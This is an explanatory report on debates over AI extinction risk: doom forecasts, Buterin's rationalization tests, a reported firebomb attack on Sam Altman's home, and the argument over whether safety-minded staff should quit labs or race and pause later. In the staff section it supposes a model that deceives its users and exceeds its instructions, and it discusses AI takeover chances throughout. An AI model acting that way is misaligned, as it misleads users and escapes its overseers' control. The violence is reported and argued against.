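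Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could repeat his calculation, but there are no records of earlier AI takeovers to calculate from. A single year without a takeover would also show little, because someone who gave takeover a 10% chance that year would have put 90% on that outcome, and someone who thought takeover impossible would have put 100% on it. Christiano's forecast of superintelligence is easier to test. If labs have not slowed down and superintelligence still doesn't exist by November 2027, someone who thought it impossible will have given that outcome about 1.5 times the probability Christiano did.

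### Which ideas came before the money

Buterin also tests for rationalization by asking whether a line of thought existed before anyone could profit from it. This report, not Buterin, applies that test to the two camps here. The fear of extinction does fairly well, since Yudkowsky was writing in 2008 about unfinished AIs whose aims might contain errors, long before AI companies were worth fortunes. People can now sell books and build careers on that fear, so recent arguments for it deserve more suspicion than the old ones.

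The case for acceleration partly passes this test. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Mechanize's founders quote, described independent discovery as the normal pattern in science decades before anyone sold AI. But the founders' advice to hasten the automation of every job serves their own company. The test also can't detect people who rationalize for reasons other than money. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky's methods resemble theology, and people prophesied that the world was about to end long before anyone could profit from AI.

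### From belief to violence

A person who thinks AI will kill everyone may conclude that almost any act that might prevent this is justified. On 10 April 2026, according to the authorities, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an exterior gate on fire. According to court documents, he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). The authorities allege that he had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman, and that he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour after the attack (CP24, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

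Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and other crimes, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial, and that new details emerged about his mental health.

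One case can't show how often fear of extinction leads to violence. Christiano thinks an AI takeover may be about as likely as not, and he has responded by giving lectures and joining the board of OpenAI's foundation. To go from that belief to an attack, a person must also assume that killing one executive would slow AI down and would not make things worse in some other way. The first assumption is doubtful because several labs are close competitors. The inevitability argument is fairly strong here, because someone else would very probably take the executive's place.

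Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of halting AI development, opposed killing for the greater good in 2008, but his rule covered only innocent people who have helped you. An attacker who blames Altman for humanity's coming death would not consider him innocent, so he could kill Altman without thinking he had broken the rule. A rule against killing anyone to stop AI would be safer, because an attacker could not escape it by deciding that his victim was guilty.

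## Whether people who fear AI should help build it

Many people who fear AI work for the companies that build it. Some want a careful company to reach superintelligence before a careless one does, and others hope to make their employer more careful. Buterin gave reasons to distrust both aims in his 2025 essay, and a year later he and Alexander argued about them in public.

### Gathering power and working from within

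Buterin points out that an altruist who wants power to save the world acts like an egomaniac who wants it for himself until the last moment, when only the altruist uses it for everybody. Before then, both must raise money, win allies and outpace their rivals. By the time they act differently, it may be too late to stop either of them. Outsiders learn little from a company's promise to use its power well, because both kinds of person would make that promise.

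The altruist may also change his mind along the way. Buterin illustrates this with money that grows by 7% a year while its owner's commitment to the original cause fades by 10% a year. After ten years there is 1.97 times as much money but only 35% of the commitment, so the money is worth 69% of its starting value to the cause (1.97 × 0.35), and the owner would have done better to give it away at once. Waiting is better only if commitment fades by less than about 6.5% a year.

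The calculation assumes that people who lose their commitment merely stop helping. On that assumption, staying looks better if influence grows much faster than 7% a year, as it can inside a successful AI lab. Suppose instead that each year one in ten of those still committed changes sides, and then does the cause as much harm as they would have done good. After ten years, 35% are still helping and 65% are doing harm. The group is then harmful overall, and faster growth in its influence increases the harm.

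Buterin is also sceptical of employees who say they can do more from within, and compares them to Russia's technocrats. Skilled economists and administrators kept the Russian state working through the war in Ukraine, whatever some of them privately thought of it. A safety researcher can be in a similar position, since making a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the sales help pay for the next model. The researcher can also justify staying whatever happens, by treating any improvement in the lab's safety as proof that he is helping and a lack of improvement as proof that he is needed even more.

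He advises people who work on AI safety not to work for a company that is speeding up fully autonomous frontier AI, and not to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone whose salary, shares and friends all come from the labs has many reasons to decide that the labs are doing good.

People can play down the risks of AI for reasons other than money. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, spent his career mainly in universities. In an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he admits that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix in time.

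### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander posted *Against SURA* on the forum LessWrong around the start of November 2026. SURA is his label for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which he defines by three demands. AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its competitors. Countries that take alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries don't.

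In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this definition and sets out Alexander's argument before disagreeing with it. Alexander's first choice is Plan A, a global pause in AI development. He thinks it probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, the fallback in which safety-minded labs use their lead to work on alignment. Plan A needs public concern, informed politicians and technology for verifying that everyone has stopped. Plan C needs people who care about alignment inside the leading companies, and SURA would remove them.

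If a careful lab stops alone, a less careful competitor soon takes the lead, and the careful lab has less influence over what gets built. Alexander also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely.

Some invented numbers show what his argument depends on. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and people would have a 90% chance of surviving with one. Without one, they would have a 50% chance as long as the most careful labs stayed ahead. The overall chance of survival is then 54%. Now suppose those labs stop alone, and the chance of surviving without a global pause falls to 45%. Their stopping would have to double the chance of a global pause, to 20%, to keep the overall chance of survival at 54%.

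But if the chance of surviving without a pause was only 10%, and stopping cut it to 9%, raising the chance of a pause from 10% to just over 11% would make up for the loss. A person who expects alignment to fail in a race loses little by giving up Plan C. Alexander accepts that SURA makes more sense to people who think this, or who think that racing to build superintelligence is wrong whatever the consequences.

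Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well fail and that people need a fallback, and calls this Alexander's best point. But he disputes how often the two plans conflict. He thinks raising awareness can help both, and that moderate versions of SURA would probably improve even Plan C. He also starts with a different burden of proof, which is that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

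### Would you accept the plan from a rival?

Buterin replied on 28 November and said he had only medium confidence in his views. In Plan C, as he describes it, the companies that care about alignment race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe and release it just before the other companies catch up.

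This summary is a critic's, and it covers only what happens after Plan A has failed. Alexander replied that he had said repeatedly that his first choice was a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepted that these companies might not agree on one. But neither choice rules out racing until the pause begins, and Buterin objects mainly to the race.

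Buterin judges the plan by a version of the Golden Rule that he learned partly from Alexander's own essays: treat people in a way that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He also borrows Alexander's distinction between symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, and asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right. A lead in AI is a symmetric weapon because a reckless company can use it as easily as a careful one. Buterin thinks Plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as cruder calls for American dominance, since supporters of both believe that AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should build it first.

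A company following Plan C should therefore ask whether it would accept the plan from a rival. Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab each consider themselves the careful one. Each speeds up to stay ahead of the other, so neither gets the lead it planned to use for safety. SURA easily passes this test because there would be no race if everyone stopped. Alexander objects that not everyone will stop, and a rule that works well when everyone follows it can work badly for someone who follows it alone.

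The result of the test also depends on how someone describes the plan. A fair-minded person could accept the rule "The most careful lab should lead" even when it benefits a rival. "Any lab that thinks it is the most careful should try to lead" is a much worse rule, but the first tends to turn into it when there is no judge whom all the labs trust.

Alexander answers with four analogies, which Ben Pace quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). Alexander thinks both main American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukrainians to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but doesn't think a country should give up all its own while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it so that bad people won't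 dominate public debate. He says none of these analogies is perfect.

These comparisons all understate the risk that helping to build AI could add to the danger. A Ukrainian soldier does not bring his own country closer to extinction by fighting, and voting for the Democrats does not make the Republicans more dangerous. Nuclear disarmament is the closest comparison, but a government can keep its bombs in storage, while many people in this dispute fear that a lab could not control a superintelligence it had built.

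Pace offers analogies in which the lesser evil is as dangerous as the greater one. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government. A second group arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that defeated one group should reward the other or arrest it too. In another, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, so that it can take power before a rival does.

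These comparisons represent the danger more fairly but leave out Alexander's problem. Pace puts the reader in charge of a government that has already stopped one threat and can punish the other, but Plan C is for a world in which nobody has stopped either. Pace's last analogy is closer to Alexander's problem. In it, an AI safety company has started building a doomsday device because it thinks its staff are more upstanding and slightly better at safety than a competitor's, and an employee must decide whether to stay.

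### Do labs spend their lead on safety?

Plan C works only if a careful lab has a lead and uses it to reduce risk. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who supports Alexander, argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that a company can make AI safer by paying for more monitoring during training, or by waiting when something looks risky. Both are expensive, so a company can afford them only if it is ahead and has some market power. If the leaders paused now, he says, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

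Decker thinks that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, and that a pause today would therefore waste the lead. But Christiano estimates that a takeover within that time may be about as likely as not, and if that is right, waiting is far more dangerous. Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has succeeded, so people who ask for a pause until it has are really asking for a permanent stop. This uncertainty is just as much of a problem for Plan C, because a lab that can never know whether its AI is aligned can't know when it has spent enough time on alignment. It will probably stop when its lead runs out.

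Mechanize, a company trying to automate every job, sponsored Decker's post. He discloses this, links to its job openings and promises that his views are independent. The sponsorship is a reason to check his facts, but his point about the cost of safety is ordinary economics and doesn't depend on his motives. It shows that companies with a lead can afford caution, but not that they will choose it over selling more or extending the lead.

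The lead may also be very short. The LessWrong writer CA23 argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic is in effect following something like Plan C, racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then pausing to work on alignment. CA23 expects the company to have less than a month for that work. If so, Anthropic would have to solve in a few weeks a problem that researchers have worked on for many years, though AI might do much of the work. A longer lead would help, but a company can get one only by racing harder or by persuading its rivals to slow down.

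### Would other labs follow?

No frontier lab has stopped training on its own, so nobody knows whether the others would follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggests how a lab could find out while limiting its losses. The lab would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller research on capabilities too, and would move its staff to alignment and products. If the other labs didn't stop as well, it would resume training. Irving says that Alexander attacked a weak version of this idea and that he admits this deep in his own post.

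The lab can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating one definition with every competitor. It can strengthen the definition later as others join.

Irving doubts that it would be any easier for a lab to promise to stop when the others do, because the lab would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, and companies seldom do that. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, since the lab must eventually decide whether the others have followed. But by then it has at least stopped, which gives its rivals something to respond to.

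A lab with a three-month lead can pause for one month and still be two months ahead, but a lab that leads by less than a month would lose its whole lead. A supporter of Plan C would add that a month of alignment work is worth more later, when researchers can study the more dangerous model. Still, Irving's proposal answers the complaint that people who want to stop have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

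Labs do sometimes copy one another in smaller matters. CA23, who is mostly critical of Anthropic, thinks it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That supports Buterin's view that one company can set an example, but it also supports staying in the race, because Anthropic set this example while competing. Labs that adopted a rival's safety practices might not follow it in giving up training, which is a much bigger sacrifice.

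### What staff have achieved by staying and by leaving

Staff who stay can restrain a lab most easily when caution is also good for its business. Suppose they find, shortly before a release, that a model deceives its users and exceeds its instructions. Customers don't want such a model either, so the company has commercial reasons to hold it back. Under Plan C, a company would have to make a much greater sacrifice, holding back a model that worked well while a competitor caught up. And a model that is hard to contain is dangerous inside the company even if it is never released.

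Employees who leave can attract a lot of attention. Jacob Coxon, a senior employee of Anthropic, resigned in September because he thought an AI able to improve itself might lead to human extinction. Matthew Yglesias, a journalist who had followed AI safety for years, recalls in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (2026) that he didn't think much of the resignation at first, but it became a huge national story. Mowshowitz thinks quitting while raising the alarm obviously works, and Coxon's case supports him, at least on publicity. But a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already made people anxious, and another resignation at a quieter time might get much less coverage.

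Coxon also had help from people who stayed. Others had resigned with similar warnings, but key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). By October, researchers were leading what Maria Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) called a rebellion at their companies. If everyone who agreed with Coxon had left earlier, nobody inside could have backed him up.

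The main drawback of telling all worried staff to quit is that fewer people remain to object to a dangerous release. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them would object. If 150 of them resign, the objectors fall from 20% of the researchers to about 6%. This loss matters most if the lab listens to objectors. If it ignores them, they lose little influence by leaving, and the lab loses their labour.

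People can also leave without accepting the rest of SURA. David Robinson, who led transparency for OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Nuclear plants keep running under strict rules, so his proposal calls for much more caution while allowing the work to continue.

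### What each argument would forbid

An argument has little galaxy-brain resistance if it permits whatever its user already wanted to do. SURA does well by this standard because it forbids a worried researcher to work at any frontier lab, even one that pays well and seems much better than its rivals. Quitting usually costs him money, so he has little reason to talk himself into it. A competitor could still use SURA selfishly by urging the leading lab to stop, but anyone can check whether that competitor has stopped too. SURA's drawback is that it still applies when a careful lab's withdrawal would clearly make a catastrophe more likely.

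Plan C forbids much less. A lab that took it seriously could not reject a global pause that its rivals would keep, release an AI before working on its alignment, or use its lead only for profit. But the hardest of these duties apply only once the lab is most powerful and has the most to lose. Until then, a sincere lab and a greedy one can both race, as Buterin warned in his first essay. People worried about safety helped found OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and each added a competitor to the race.

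The lesser-evil argument has a similar weakness. Employees of almost any lab can name a worse one, so the argument rules out only the lab that everybody agrees is the worst. It is still sometimes right, and outsiders can get evidence by comparing how labs' models behave in tests. Similarly, both sides in a war may say they are defending themselves, but outsiders can find out which of them invaded.

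A lab could make Plan C harder to abuse by publishing in advance how large a lead it needs, which test results would make it stop, and which outsiders will judge the results. If it kept racing without meeting these conditions, everyone could see that it had broken its word. Before joining a lab, a person can similarly write down what would make them resign and give the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.
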